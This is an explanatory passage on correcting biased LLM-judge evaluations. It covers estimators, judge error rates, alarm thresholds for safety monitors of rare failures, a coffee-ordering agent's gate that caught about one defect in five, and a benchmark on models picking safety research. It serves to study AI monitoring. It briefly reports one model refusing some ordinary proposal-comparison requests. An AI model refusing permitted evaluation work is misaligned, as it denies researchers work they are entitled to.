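The ranking of estimators changes if the labelled answers have a different share of good answers than the batch under evaluation. Suppose the analyst calibrates B on a set where 60% of answers are good, then uses it on a new batch where only 30% are. B passes 64.4% of the new batch. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives (0.644 − 0.50)/0.48 = 30%. PPI still subtracts 18.8 points and gives 45.6%. The efficient estimator still counts 75% of passes as good and gives 50%.

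Rogan–Gladen works because it requires only that H and F be the same in both sets, and neither depends on the share of good answers. The other estimators assume that an answer the judge passes is equally likely to be good in both sets, but that probability falls when good answers are rarer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirms this in simulations where the share of good answers in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%.

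H and F measured on one model's answers may not be valid for another's, because a judge's error rates often depend on whose answers it reads. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers from two models, but 30% of bad answers from the first and 50% from the second. If 60% of the second model's answers are good, the judge passes 74% of them. Correcting that rate with the first model's H and F gives (0.74 − 0.30)/0.60 = 73%, which reduces the error only from 14 percentage points to about 13.

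*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Estimator | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.003 |
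| Raw verdicts | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero. That was worse than the raw result. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts barely separated Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

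The PPI++ estimate had the right direction, but the gap was three times too large. With the other judge, Gemma 4 31B, the estimate was almost the same, at +0.137. When J is this low, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, so a labelled sample that happened to favour Gemma could explain both results.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the two, ΔJ, with confidence intervals. In biology the interval for ΔJ was far from zero, which would have been a clear warning. In maths it included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically tied. A ΔJ interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing labels when the models perform similarly.

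PPI++ has the same problem, because Fiedler shows that adapting it to use another model's labels turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Checking that the error rates carry over also requires labels from each model, so sharing saves fewer labels than expected.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

When labels are scarce, an analyst can also rule out implausible error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use maximum likelihood to estimate how often a model fails, while keeping the judge's hit rate (the share of failures it detects) and false-alarm rate within limits. The limits are 75% credible intervals from the labelled cases, so they narrow as labels accumulate.

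On a set of toxic comments and a set of unsafe model outputs, this method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and the efficient estimator, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A second version groups the cases by the judge's confidence and sets separate limits for each group. It cut the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to around 40% more labels. Its gains were largest when there were few labels.

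Setting limits on the judge's assumed error rates introduces some bias. If the limits exclude the true rates, the estimate stays wrong however many verdicts the analyst collects. Shen and colleagues show that when the rates are fixed at slightly wrong values, a mistake in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal mistake in the hit rate, where θ is the true failure rate. When 1% of cases are failures, the ratio is 99.

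When failures are rare, a small error in the measured false-alarm rate can greatly distort the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the failure rate. Suppose 1% of cases are failures, and a judge catches 84.1% of them but wrongly flags 15.9% of harmless cases. It flags 16.6% of all cases, nearly all of them harmless. If the analyst measures the false-alarm rate one percentage point too low, the estimate is 2.4% instead of 1%. If the measurement is one percentage point too high, the estimate is below zero.

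### Setting an alarm threshold for rare failures

A judge with a d′ of 2 and its criterion at the midpoint would grade ordinary answers decently but work poorly as an alarm. In 10,000 cases with 100 failures, it would catch 84 failures and raise 1,571 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms would be real.

Landy's formula for the best criterion gives a better threshold, and it follows from comparing expected costs. Let x be the strength of the evidence that a case is a failure, measured from the midpoint between harmless cases and failures. An alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

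P(failure) × f₁(x) × cost of a miss > P(harmless) × f₀(x) × cost of a false alarm

Here f₁(x) and f₀(x) are the heights of the two bell curves at x. When the curves are equally wide, f₁(x)/f₀(x) = exp(d′ × x), so the best threshold is

c = (1/d′) × ln{[P(harmless) × cost of a false alarm]/[P(failure) × cost of a miss]}

The table applies the formula to a judge with a d′ of 2 that monitors 10,000 cases, 100 of them failures. The second column gives the threshold in standard deviations above the mean of the harmless cases.

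| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 1.8 | 3.0 | 16 | 13 | 54% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 44 | 158 | 22% |
| 99 | 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 1,000 | −0.2 | 98 | 5,565 | 2% |

A threshold three standard deviations above the harmless mean makes most alarms real, but it misses 84 of the 100 failures. It is the best choice only if a miss is about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. The midpoint is best if a miss is 99 times as bad, because that exactly offsets the rarity of failures. For a monitor of dangerous behaviour, it may well be reasonable to treat a miss as at least 99 times as bad, and in that case a threshold can be well set even if only 5% of its alarms are real.

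In practice, the limit is often how many alarms people can review. If they can review about 200, this judge can catch about 44 of the 100 failures. A judge with a d′ of 3 and the same false-alarm rate would catch about 80. Changing the weaker judge's threshold to catch that many would produce many more false alarms.

The strict thresholds are also the hardest to set correctly because they depend on the far tail of the harmless cases, where real evidence may not follow a bell curve. To confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 0.135%, the rate at three standard deviations, a developer would need about 2,200 harmless cases with no false alarms.

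### A gate that reported no failures

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a live monitor on an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Simulated customers held conversations with the agent in English, Mandarin or both. An AI judge scored each conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether to record a failure. People then read the transcripts in full.

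In one batch, people found nine recurring kinds of problem, of which the gate had caught two. In another, of 100 conversations, the gate recorded no failures, but people confirmed 23 separate defects. Pooling several batches, Zhang and colleagues put the gate's catch rate at about 18%, though they warn that what was counted differed between batches.

The AI judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 described problems with the customer's cart or with confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of these under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category. The gate used neither the scores nor the notes. It recorded a failure only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

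The catch rate of one in five therefore measures the whole system and is only weak evidence of the judge's discriminability. In signal detection terms, the gate had an almost infinitely strict criterion for quality problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories and letting the judge's notes trigger the gate.

That would probably catch more defects, but it might also raise many false alarms. When two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations from the project, at least one of them found a defect in 16, or 20%. The judge had written notes on 57% of conversations. If defects were equally common in both sets, people would find a defect in at most about a third of the conversations with notes. The two readers often missed defects that the other found, so the true share may be higher.

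The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot correct the gate's reported failure rate of zero. When the formula is applied to an alarm rate of zero instead of a pass rate, its numerator is zero or negative whatever the true failure rate is. If the gate's hit rate is also zero and it never raises a false alarm, the formula becomes 0/0.

A report of zero failures limits the possible defect rate only if the gate's hit rate is known. If the gate reliably caught one defective conversation in five, 100 conversations without an alarm would rule out a defect rate above about 15%. If it caught one in 50, the same result would be compatible with a defect in every conversation. The batch of 23 missed defects is consistent with a hit rate anywhere from zero to about 14%, so the absence of alarms sets no upper limit on the defect rate.

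### Judging research proposals

Correcting a pass rate fixes the average but not the individual verdicts, which matter when a judge has to choose which piece of work to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

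The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. If both the model and the researchers chose without bias, d′ would be 0.36 for the model and 1.04 for the researchers.

Position bias probably doesn't explain the low scores. Each model judged every pair in both orders and under two prompts, and its verdict came from the average of the four probabilities. (Fable 5 refused some requests, which affected 9 of its 184 combinations of pair and prompt. For the refused requests, the researchers used its answer in the other order, its answer at a lower effort setting or an answer from Opus 4.8.) Fable 5 also scored 58% when it rated proposals one at a time, where there is no order to favour.

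The order of the answers changed the probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and models with larger shifts tended to score lower. This doesn't show that order caused the errors, because a judge with poor discriminability would show larger shifts anyway. In the logistic model, a position bias of fixed size moves the probability most when the judge has little preference between the answers.

Baig and colleagues found a different bias that swapping can't remove. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

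The scores are too imprecise to rank the models. On 92 independent pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would reach 60% about half the time. The ranking also changed with the prompt. The main test asked models to predict a particular researcher's scores. When the prompt asked for the models' own opinions instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and the much older Haiku 4.5 from 56% to 62%, both ahead of Fable 5. The best evidence that Fable 5 has some ability is that its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and that more reasoning also raised its score when it rated proposals separately, though both tests used the same pairs.

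Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, and the lowest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 41%. A score reliably below 50% would mean that the model tends to prefer what the researchers reject, but with 92 pairs, only a score below about 40% would be good evidence of that.

Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark largely measures agreement with three people. If researchers were equally accurate and made independent errors, 77% agreement would imply that each was right about 87% of the time, and a perfect judge would score only about 87%. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models used little reasoning and had no web search. The researchers and models might both have judged differently with more time and information.

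Even so, the results are a good reason not to let these models select safety research on their own. A judge that agrees with experts on 60% of pairs in either order has a J of 0.2, so the Rogan–Gladen formula would multiply errors in its measured win rates by five. The formula also wouldn't make the judge's choice on any given pair more reliable.

Models that agree poorly with researchers about proposals may still be good at research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and measured how efficiently they designed experiments and learned from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human expert on each task while using less than half as much computing for its experiments. Those tasks have measurable outcomes, whereas TASTE compares a model's opinion of an untested plan with a researcher's.
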